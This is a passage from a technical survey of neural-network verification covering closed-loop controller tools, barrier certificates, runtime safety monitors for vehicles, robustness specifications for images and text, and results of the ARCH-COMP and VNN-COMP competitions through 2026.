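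Solving a differential equation for each neuron is slow, so in the 2020 version of Verisig, Ivanov and colleagues approximated the sigmoid with a Taylor series with a proven error bound. On four test problems, including an autonomous racing car, this made Verisig about ten times more scalable without loss of precision. They also tried an MILP version that enclosed the sigmoid between piecewise-linear functions. It matched Verisig on small networks with few inputs, but became much slower and less precise as the network, the number of inputs or the set of starting states grew.

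Ivanov and colleagues also examined whether an algorithm can, in principle, settle every question about a sigmoid network. Such an algorithm exists for ReLU networks with linear constraints, since a MILP describes them exactly. One also exists for sigmoid networks with several hidden layers if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, one exists whether or not the conjecture is true, provided that certain exponentials of the biases and input limits are rational.

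NNV is more modular. It computes the controller's possible outputs with star sets and passes them to CORA, a separate tool that computes the plant's next states. When Ivanov and colleagues tuned NNV and Verisig to take about the same time on a cruise-control problem, Verisig's reachable sets were much smaller. They suspect that NNV loses precision when it passes sets between the network and the plant, the weakness illustrated by the example with x and u.

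### The 2019 competition

In 2019 the ARCH workshop's yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems added a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes how NNV, Sherlock and Verisig performed on five problems. The developers ran the tools on their own computers, so small differences in running time mean little.

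| Problem | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time horizon | NNV | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 in each of 5 | 5 s | proved | proved, under 4 s for part of the set | proved for part of the set |
| Sliding-mode example | 3 | 300, 200 | 2 s | out of memory | proved, 41 s | no result |
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 100, 100, 100 | 20 s | computed the reachable set | proved, 19 s | no result |
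| Car steering to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | no result | proved, 329 s | no result |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 24, 48, 12 | 12 s | no result | no result | proved for 0.5 s, for part of the set |

In the cruise-control problem, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The network must keep the distance between them above 10 + 1.4·v, where v is the speed of the car behind. At the start, the actual distance is between 79 and 100, and v is about 30, so the minimum allowed distance is about 52. In the separate benchmark paper, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV took 305 seconds on average to prove this property.

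Sherlock and Verisig were each run on only part of the starting set. Sherlock's run covered one twentieth of the lead car's possible starting positions. Verisig's run also used narrower ranges for the other car's position and for both speeds, and covering the whole set would take 640 pieces of that size. Verisig did not support ReLUs, so its developers trained a new tanh controller with three hidden layers, and its proof applies to that network rather than the original.

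The main difficulty was often something other than the controller's size. NNV ran out of memory on the three-variable problem because CORA kept splitting the plant's states as the over-approximation grew. NNV could not be used on the steering problem because that version supported only one control output. Sherlock spent 95.7% of its time on the network in the three-variable problem, but only 1.8% in the steering problem, where Flow* took 97.3%. The steering controller acts 50 times within the horizon, compared with four times in the three-variable problem.

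None of the tools could handle the cart-pole properly. Its controller pushes the cart left or right with full force, depending on which of two outputs is larger. When some states in the current set lead to a left push and others to a right push, the verifier has to follow both, so the number of paths can double at every step. Verisig's developers divided one hundredth of the starting set into 100 pieces, and each piece took 947 seconds on average. At that rate, verifying half a second of the cart-pole's motion for the whole starting set would take about 110 days of computation.

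Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method yet existed for verifying hybrid systems with neural network controllers. They also noted that the networks were small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five inputs and two outputs.

### Putting a sensor in the loop

These controllers take quantities such as speed and distance directly as input. Many robots instead rely on sensors that produce large arrays of numbers, and a closed-loop proof for such a robot needs a formula for the sensor's output in every state.

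Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) found such a formula for a simplified LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Their robot moves through a map in which every obstacle has straight sides and a fixed position, and its LIDAR measures along a fixed set of directions. Suppose that a beam leaves position x in direction d and hits a wall described by a·p = b. The measured distance is

(b − a·x)/(a·d),

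which is linear in x. It stays linear as long as the beam hits the same wall. The team therefore divided the map into regions in which every beam hits one particular wall. Within a region, the sensor is a linear function of position, the network consists of ReLUs, and the robot's motion is linear too, so an SMT-based solver can determine which regions the robot may enter next. The result is a finite graph of regions, and a standard search of the graph identifies the starting positions from which the robot cannot hit an obstacle.

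The proof covers only this map. Moving a wall changes the formulas, and a moving obstacle adds variables to the state. The model also leaves out measurement noise and walls that reflect poorly. The method doesn't require a list of valid sensor readings, because the map and the robot's position determine each reading, but there is no equally simple formula for camera images.

### Certificates for unlimited time

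All three tools in the 2019 competition analyzed the system only up to a fixed time horizon. Extending the horizon takes more computation and usually makes the bounds looser. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that reachability over unlimited time is undecidable for nonlinear plants. They name barrier certificates, which none of the tools used, as a promising way to get guarantees without a time limit.

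A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 in the next state.

Together, the three conditions imply that the system can never reach an unsafe state. In the example with x′ = x + u, let the states with |x| ≥ 2 be unsafe, and take B(x) = x² − 1. The first two conditions hold. The third requires that |x′| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1, and the linear bounds calculated earlier prove that |x′| ≤ 0.75, so a bound over one step is enough to guarantee safety for all time. The separate intervals give only |x′| ≤ 1.5, so they cannot prove the third condition.

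For a plant that changes continuously, the third condition becomes a requirement on the derivative. Wherever B(x) = 0, B must be falling:

∇B(x) · f(x, h(x)) < 0.

Finding B is difficult. Tuncali and colleagues (2018) fitted a candidate to simulated runs, then used an SMT solver to check the conditions for all states, including those that no simulation had visited. They demonstrated this on a simple model of a car that follows a path. If the search finds no suitable candidate, the loop may still be safe.

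A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target, as well as avoiding danger. The function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the example, V(x) = x² works because one step reduces it to 0.25x².

The conditions for both kinds of certificate have the form "if the input lies in X, the output lies in Y". An engineer can therefore combine the controller, a model of the plant and the certificate into one large network and give it to an ordinary verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included two sets of such problems.

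The first, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. Each of its 80 queries covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, around the target. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, within a total time budget of 0.6 hours. NNV and PyRAT, another verifier, found only some of the counterexamples and proved nothing. However, a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the quadrotor itself only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

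In the second set, cersyve, the certificate is a neural network, and the controlled systems have two to six state variables. The verifier must prove that every state the certificate classifies as safe respects the constraints, and that the system never leaves this set of states. The proof has to cover the entire bounded state space, unlike a proof of robustness. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and vibecheck settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. Each control task comes with a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning repaired the certificates.

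Another 50 queries concern nonlinear cruise control. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one query received contradictory answers. The organizers accept counterexamples that miss the required output by up to 0.0001, which probably explains the conflict.

### Closed-loop tools in 2026

The ARCH competition has continued every year. In 2023, two of the three tools could verify more problems than in 2022. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, which ran four tools on 12 problems, all on the same hardware. None of the four had its own entry in 2019, although one of them, CORA, computed the plant's states for NNV that year.

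All four tools keep some link between the state and the controller's output, but they do it in different ways:

| Tool | Controller | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds from CROWN or α-CROWN | Taylor models from Flow* |
| immrax | linear bounds from CROWN | intervals or polytopes |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |

Polynomial zonotopes extend ordinary zonotopes with products of the noise symbols, so they can describe curved sets. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, inserts its linear bounds symbolically into the Taylor models. It also splits the set of states and analyses the pieces in parallel on CPUs and GPUs. immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but in the competition problems each output stays constant until the next reading, so immrax solves a slightly different problem from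 the other tools.

The tools also look for failures. CORA starts with random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and does not prove that the violation is real.

The problems have grown more in variety than in size. The cruise controller still has five layers of 20 neurons, and the steering controller still has one layer of 500. The 2019 version of the cart-on-a-spring problem required the state to stay between −1 and 1, but the 2026 version allows −2 to 2, so successes from the two years are not directly comparable.

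VerticalCAS, one of the problems in the 2026 set, uses nine networks to advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. Each network has five layers of 20 neurons. Two aircraft must never come within 100 feet of each other vertically while they are within 500 feet horizontally. The latest advisory determines which network runs next, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations, so a verifier has to follow many combinations of advisories and accelerations. The system is much smaller than ACAS Xu, but the requirement covers the aircraft's paths as well as the advice.

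In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still named scale as the central obstacle. They wrote that the best closed-loop tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. Tools that propagate sets lose too much precision, and tools that encode the whole loop as a MILP cannot handle large networks.

Their own verifier, CLIPPER, applies the approach of α,β-CROWN to the entire loop. It treats all the time steps as one long network, with a copy of the controller for each step, and encloses the nonlinear parts of the plant between linear functions, just as CROWN encloses a sigmoid. Bound propagation can then express a late state in terms of the starting state, without replacing the set by a box after every step as in the example of the turning square. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits a neuron in one of the controller copies or the range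 of a state variable at one step. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but each extra time step still adds neurons and states that may need splitting.

### Monitors and shields

An engineer who cannot prove a control loop safe can instead monitor it at run time and keep a verified backup controller ready to take over. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor checks at each step whether the backup could still keep the plant safe after the network's next action, and switches to the backup if it could not.

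For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop if the backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the network keeps the speed constant, the car travels 3 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over before the distance falls below 78 metres.

A shield uses a model of the controlled system to compute which actions are safe in each state, and replaces the network's action only if it is not one of them. The network regains control at the next step.

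Neither calculation uses the network's internals, so the amount of computation does not depend on the network's size, and the guarantee still holds after retraining. Researchers have used this kind of reasoning about the plant alone to keep unmanned aircraft inside permitted areas. However, the guarantee depends on the model of the plant, the sensors and the backup. If a wet road halves the car's braking power, the car needs 150 metres to stop, and the monitor in the example intervenes far too late. The monitor does not intervene at all if the distance comes from a neural network that fails to recognize the obstacle in a camera image.

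A safe backup action must also exist. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and its backup must find a safe path for as long as the danger lasts. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming weaker brakes or larger measurement errors, but the monitor then takes over more often, and the vehicle loses more of the performance they chose a neural network for.

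## Which properties could be specified and which could not

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers proved properties that they could write as constraints on numbers. They could not prove that a car's network would recognize every obstacle, because the proof would need a formal statement of which camera images contain an obstacle, and nobody knew how to write one. A monitor with a verified backup controller cannot protect the car when its network fails to recognize an obstacle.

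### Kinds of property

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The answer stays the same within ε of one input | A digit classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to 0.1 |
| Output range | The output stays between two limits | A classifier's confidence that a picture shows a zero stays between 74.36% and 99.98% while eight pixels vary |
| Rule over a region | Every input in a region gets an acceptable output | An ACAS Xu network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching |
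| Monotonicity | Raising an input never lowers the output | A network that estimates how many records match a database query gives a larger estimate for a larger input |
| Equivalence | Two networks give the same or nearly the same output for every input | A compressed network agrees with the original |

The first three examples are results from 2017 and 2018, and the other two are more recent. The database networks are among the test problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) mentions equivalence after retraining or compression as a use for its specification language.

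Checking monotonicity or equivalence means comparing two runs, so the verifier has to analyse two networks together. In the toy network, raising x1 never lowers y. To prove this, an engineer feeds (x1, x2) to one copy and (x1′, x2) to another, requires x1 ≤ x1′, and checks whether y can exceed y′. The network is not monotonic in x2, because when x1 = 0, y falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0.

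To illustrate equivalence, suppose the engineer simplifies the toy network by setting both weights of x2 to zero. The new output, 2·ReLU(x1), differs from the old one by as much as 1, for example at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Checking equivalence involves both networks, which doubles the number of ReLUs, as in Katz and colleagues' check of robustness over all inputs.

### Aircraft states and photographs

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, all physical quantities, so five ranges describe a whole class of encounters. An aviation engineer knows what the advice should be in many of these encounters.

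Photographs have no such list of ranges. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) discusses an emergency braking system whose network detects vehicles and pedestrians in images of 1,000 × 600 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the number of possible images has about 4.3 million digits. An engineer would need a formal definition of each type of road user to specify the right answer for every image, which Seshia and colleagues consider extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

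The set of images that contain a pedestrian is hard to specify because of its shape as well as its size. If one picture shows a dark pedestrian in front of a light wall and another has light and dark exactly reversed, their average is uniform grey. Any convex set that contains both pictures, such as a box or zonotope, also contains this grey image, which shows no pedestrian. A union of many small sets could avoid this, but nobody can list the sets. A formula that picked out exactly the images with pedestrians would also be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

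In machine learning, labelled examples usually take the place of a specification, but they give the right answer only for those examples. Local robustness extends each image's label to all inputs in a small box around that image.

### What a proof around test images leaves open

These boxes exclude many images that a person would consider the same. Suppose a verifier has proved a digit classifier robust at ε = 0.1 around a picture of a 7. If someone moves the 7 one pixel to the right, some pixels along its edges may change from black to white. That is a change of 1, or ten times ε, so the proof does not cover the moved picture.

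Certified accuracy is a statistic about a sample. MIPVerify proved one network robust on 95.62% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, which suggests a rate between about 95.2% and 96.0% for new images from the same source. This result gives no such estimate for digits from a different scanner or in another country's handwriting.

The proof also depends on the original label. If someone labelled a picture of a 7 as a 1 and the network also answers 1 throughout the box, the verifier can certify that answer, and certified accuracy counts it as a success. New images have no labels once the network is in use, so a verifier can prove that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

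A proof at one radius gives no guarantee beyond it, and no classifier can be both correct and robust at every radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the box of radius 0.5 around every image contains the uniform grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier that was correct and robust around both a 3 and a 7 would therefore have to label that grey image as both digits.

### Checking every version of an image

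Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, objected that an attacker who can change any pixel to any value is often unrealistic. They restricted the attacker to a chosen transformation T, such as a rotation by an angle c. A network f is locally safe for an image x if

P(f(T(x; c))) holds for every permitted c,

where P is a check on the output. For a classifier, P might require the new answer to be among the network's top five answers for the original image. For a network that steers a car, it might require the steering angle to stay within a few degrees of the original one. The developer doesn't have to know the correct angle, only that it should hardly depend on, say, the brightness of the picture.

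The tool VeriVis relies on digital images having whole-number coordinates and colour values. Many slightly different rotation angles produce exactly the same picture after rounding, so VeriVis needs to test only one angle from each group. For a picture of 299 × 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2° either way, there are at most 95,496 angles to test. For many common transformations, the number of cases grows no faster than the cube of the image size.

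VeriVis runs the network on every case, so the network's internal structure doesn't matter. Pei and colleagues could therefore test ten large networks and five commercial image-recognition services on 12 properties. On average, VeriVis verified about 31.7% of the test images, and it found thousands of violations. Retraining on these reduced the number of violations by up to 60.2%.

The number of runs limits this method. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, checking one image takes about 16 minutes for 95,496 rotations, and more than a day if every rotation is combined with 100 levels of brightness. The guarantee also holds only for the rounding method that VeriVis assumes.

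### Proofs for continuous transformations

If the pixel values in a rotated picture can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many pictures to check. DeepPoly's proofs for rotations therefore computed an interval for each pixel and passed the resulting box to the verifier. But a single angle determines all the pixels together, and separate intervals don't record how the pixels depend on each other.

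Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, preserved it with a tool called DeepG, which bounds each pixel by linear functions of the angle. In their example, a pixel's value is 0.98 at an angle of 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians. DeepG proceeds in three steps:

1. It samples several angles and uses linear programming to find the closest line below the sampled values, here 1.07 − 0.90φ.
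2. Between the samples, the true value may be lower than this line. DeepG uses a limit on how quickly the value can change to bound the largest violation, here 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by the sum of these numbers. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower bound for every angle in the range.

DeepG finds an upper line in the same way and gives both lines to DeepPoly. The table shows results for up to 100 test images per dataset, excluding images that the network misclassified without any transformation. The attack tried 100 random versions of each image.

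| Dataset | Transformation | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5°, small changes in contrast and brightness | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
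| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

In the three rows where several parameters vary at once, intervals prove none of the images, while DeepG proves between 34% and 77%. Such combinations can still be hard for DeepG, which leaves 66% of the images in the third row unproved even though the attack fooled the network on none of them.

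Proofs of robustness to geometric transformations were at first too slow to use during training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a GPU verifier that was at least 60 times faster than earlier ones and trained networks with it. They also reported the first proofs of geometric robustness for an autonomous-driving network. In 2024, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* still described more precise methods as an open challenge.

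Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want such proofs for networks that detect runways during landing. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), their researchers Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replaced DeepG's linear programs and repeated searches with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, the new tool certified the same 98% of images as DeepG, but took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 211. Part of this 526-fold speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU.

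The tool still performs poorly on harder images, certifying 18% of TinyImageNet images for rotations of up to 5° on a network without special training for rotations. It handles only classification so far, and its developers name object detection as the next step towards verifying the runway system.

All these methods transform a flat picture. When a real camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and some disappear behind others.

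### The dispute over pixel robustness

The value of proving robustness to small changes in pixel values depends partly on whether that robustness helps with other changes. Balunović and colleagues tested this by training the same MNIST network in six ways and shifting test images by up to two pixels in each direction.

| Training | Attack succeeded | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
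| Adversarial, against pixel changes | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI, against pixel changes | 51.0% | 17.0% |
| Randomly shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Shifted images and adversarial | 1.0% | 77.0% |
| Shifted images and DiffAI | 6.0% | 66.0% |

Training against pixel changes alone barely protected the network from shifts, so pixel robustness was not a sign of general reliability in these networks. But adding adversarial training against pixel changes to training on shifted images raised the share of images proved robust to shifts from 46.5% to 77.0%. The linear bounds on a shifted image also include some images that are not exact shifts, and a network that tolerates small pixel changes is more likely to classify those correctly.

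Robustness also has a more basic justification as a minimum requirement. An engineer can specify it without defining what a pedestrian is. A change too small to see cannot alter the right answer, so a counterexample is a fault under any sensible specification. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) adds that even local proofs cover a large set of inputs that nobody has tested.

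Certified accuracy weights all errors equally, so a brief mistake about a distant parked car counts as much as failing to see a pedestrian directly ahead. Robustness alone is weak evidence of safety, although a lack of it is good evidence of a defect. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers from 2011 to 2018, Zhang and Li (2019) treated robustness and the safety of control software as separate themes.

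### Specifying the whole vehicle

Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole system first when a component is hard to specify. For example, "the car never comes within 2 metres of an obstacle" is a precise requirement, even if "obstacle" has no definition in terms of pixels. The engineer can then work out which of the network's errors could violate that requirement.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and a stationary obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. To stop at least 2 metres away, the network must recognize the obstacle before the distance falls below 27 metres. If it misses the obstacle at 35 metres but recognizes it at 30, the car can still stop in time.

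A proof of this requirement would still have to cover every image the camera could produce on the way. Researchers therefore turned to falsification, a guided search for a simulated run that breaks the requirement. The search needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about values that change over time, provides one. For the 2-metre rule, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2:

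| Obstacle recognized at | Final distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | 13 |
| 30 m | 5 m | 3 |
| 26 m | 1 m | −1 |

A negative score is a violation, so an optimizer can adjust the scene in whatever direction lowers the score.

Dreossi and colleagues avoided running the real network in most of the search. They first simulated the car with two imaginary networks, one always right and one always wrong. At 30 metres per second, the car in their example needs 56 metres to stop and hits the obstacle even with the perfect network. At 20 metres per second, the outcome depends on the network. They searched for misclassified images only in situations where the network affected the outcome, then checked whether the errors caused a violation in the complete system. Tuncali and colleagues generated driving scenarios from combinations of discrete features, such as the colours and models of nearby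 cars, and searched for collisions.

Fremont and colleagues designed Scenic, a language for describing scenes. A short Scenic program can describe a car parked at a slight angle to the kerb, and a simulator produces many pictures that fit the description. The program is a readable specification of a set of scenes, but the researchers used Scenic to generate training and test images, not to prove properties of networks.

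Falsification can show that a simulated vehicle is unsafe and give engineers a specific run to study. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe, because the search may have missed a failure, just as an attack on an image classifier can miss an adversarial example. A failure the search does find may result from an unrealistic simulator, so engineers have to check that it could happen on a road.

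### Generated images, camera movement and text

A neural network that generates images can substitute for the missing description of what a camera might record. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a generator with five inputs: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator produces an image, and a second network estimates the distance from it. The verifier treats both as one network and must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Although the largest of these networks has 68 million parameters, the input set is a five-dimensional box, as it is for ACAS Xu.

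Another set does the same for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so engineers can again state rules over physical regions. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, so they leave out rain if it never learned to draw it.

MetaRoom, a third set, uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms instead of a learned generator. A program uses a scan to compute how the picture changes as the camera moves or turns, and records each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier must prove that the network still recognizes the object. This captures perspective, which rotating a flat picture does not, but each proof covers a camera movement of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of about 0.00025°, in either direction. Covering one metre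 of camera movement would take 50,000 proofs. Recording a separate range for each pixel also loses the relationships between pixels that DeepG preserves.

Text poses a different difficulty because sentences are discrete, so one cannot be changed gradually into another. In a common solution described by Casadio and colleagues, a language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and a small network classifies the embedding. Researchers specify a region by rephrasing a sentence in many ways and drawing a box around the resulting embeddings. A typical requirement is that a chatbot should recognize every way of asking whether it is human.

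Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence. If boxes of a fixed size are drawn around single sentences, small ones are easy to verify but contain few new sentences, and larger ones are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from rephrasings were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than fixed-size boxes.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one example, a user says they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?". A language model rephrased this to ask whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the rephrased sentence's embedding lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. The competition's version of this task has 1,080 queries about boxes in 30 dimensions, from datasets on chatbot identity and medical advice. The networks have only 128 hidden neurons, and the proofs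 do not cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

### A common language for properties

Verifiers also need a standard format for properties. Most use VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticized it for having no formal definition and for allowing only one network per query. Developers had to work around such limits. In the taxiway problems, for example, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers added connections that copy the input to the output.

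In 2026, Roy and colleagues presented VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and defines mathematically what each query means. They checked the standard's consistency in Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. A query can now name several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can constrain values inside a network. It can also declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. This lets a verifier reuse bounds from one network when analysing the other.

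To check that the toy network is monotonic in x1, an engineer declares two copies of it and asks the verifier for inputs with x1 ≤ x1′, x2 = x2′ and y > y′. If none exist, the property holds. To check that two different networks are equivalent, the engineer gives them the same inputs and asks for outputs that differ by more than a chosen tolerance. For more complicated properties, *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, 2024) describes how to translate a higher-level specification into such queries automatically.

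Every problem set in the main track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and the tools could read most of these versions. Four sets in the extended track existed only in that format, including one on monotonicity and one on pairs of networks with the same structure, both based on ACAS Xu.

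## Network size and architecture

A property that is easy to state may take seconds to prove for one network and days for another. The number of neurons explains little of this difference.

### What determines the cost

A complete verifier splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, so its running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. Network size mainly affects the time per case, because the verifier must pass bounds through every layer. The number of cases can grow exponentially and depends on other factors.

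The difficulty of verifying a network depends most on the number of unstable ReLUs if the verifier splits on ReLUs, and on the number of inputs that vary if it splits the input set, as with ACAS Xu.

MIPVerify took longer to verify a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs than one with 48,064, so a neuron count can be a misleading measure of how hard a network is to verify.

The function that a network computes doesn't determine the number of unstable ReLUs either. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so that the ReLU is stable and outputs z. An engineer could replace it with

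ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z. The network still gives the same outputs, but it now has two unstable ReLUs where it had none. This is why Relusplitter can make a property harder to prove without changing what the network does.

A larger perturbation radius and greater depth also add cases to check, because both loosen the computed bounds on ReLU inputs. A verifier has to treat a ReLU as unstable whenever these bounds include zero, even if the true range of its input doesn't include zero.

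Training can outweigh the effect of the radius on verification time. Of Kaulen's 60,000 queries on recent certified-training networks, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds. Kaulen had trained a separate network for each radius. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 accounted for 658 of the timeouts, while the one for ε = 8/255 accounted for only 134, although its radius was four times as large. Training for the larger radius probably made the bounds much tighter.

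### The largest networks by 2019

By 2019, the main families of methods had reached networks of the following sizes. Times for classifiers are per image.

| Method | Network | Property | Input set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solving (Reluplex) | 300 ReLUs | never "clear of conflict" | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching | 11 minutes per network |
| SAT solving (Cheng and colleagues) | binary weights, layers of 500 neurons | no input scores highly as two different traffic signs | all inputs | 31 minutes |
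| MILP (MIPVerify) | 48,064 ReLUs | local robustness, MNIST | ε = 0.1 | 46 seconds |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 88,500 neurons | local robustness, MNIST | ε = 0.1 | 133 seconds |
| Linear bounds (Fast-Lin) | 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | local robustness, CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.0009 on average | 37 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | local robustness with 99.9% confidence, ImageNet | Euclidean radius 0.5 | 110 seconds |
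| Closed loop (Sherlock with Flow*) | 500 neurons | a car reaches its target | a set of starting states, over 10 seconds | 329 seconds |

The table leaves out MIPVerify's largest network, which misclassified most of the test images. The MIPVerify and DeepZ networks in the table were trained in ways that made them easier to verify. ResNet-50 is the only network here of a size engineers commonly used for photographs, and its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the network itself.

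These times come from different computers and different problems, so they don't show which algorithm is fastest. To compare the algorithms more directly, Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the main methods, all in Julia, and ran them on a common set of problems. This removes some accidental differences between tools, but the new versions are teaching code, and some behave differently from the originals. For example, their DLV is sound but incomplete, while the original is complete but sound only if its search tree is minimal. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the algorithms than about the largest network each original tool could handle. It also leaves out binarized networks, recurrent networks and closed loops.

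The 2019 survey by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated that state-of-the-art networks were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the best tools could handle. This is reasonable for networks trained to be easy to verify. The layer sizes of VGG-16, a photograph classifier from 2014, add up to about 13.5 million ReLUs, which is 150 times as many as DeepZ's largest network has and 280 times as many as the MIPVerify network in the table has. The estimate was far too low for complete verification of ordinarily trained networks, since VGG-16 has 45,000 times as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network.

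### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ran 13 tools on 3,373 queries from 24 problem sets in its main track, using rented machines of equal cost. On each set, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
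| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries, but this figure depends on which problems the competition includes. The participants vote on the problem sets, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. A high score also doesn't mean that a problem set is nearly solved. Kaulen's set of 60 queries on certified-training networks deliberately includes 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out before. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on this set because it did better than any other tool, although it left 22 of the queries undecided.

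vibecheck's second place shows how much AI has changed the work of building a verifier. Wehbe and Bak wrote it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines published techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and optimized linear bounds, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that may be new. It had the top score, alone or shared, on 15 of the 24 problem sets and settled only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. nnenum, an older verifier that Bak also developed, came eleventh with 489.3 points, though it entered only about half of the problem sets and ran without a GPU.

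The aircraft networks are no longer a serious test of speed. The competition checks the first four of the original ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each settled every query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network for property 1. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the same property and had timed out on the other four networks.

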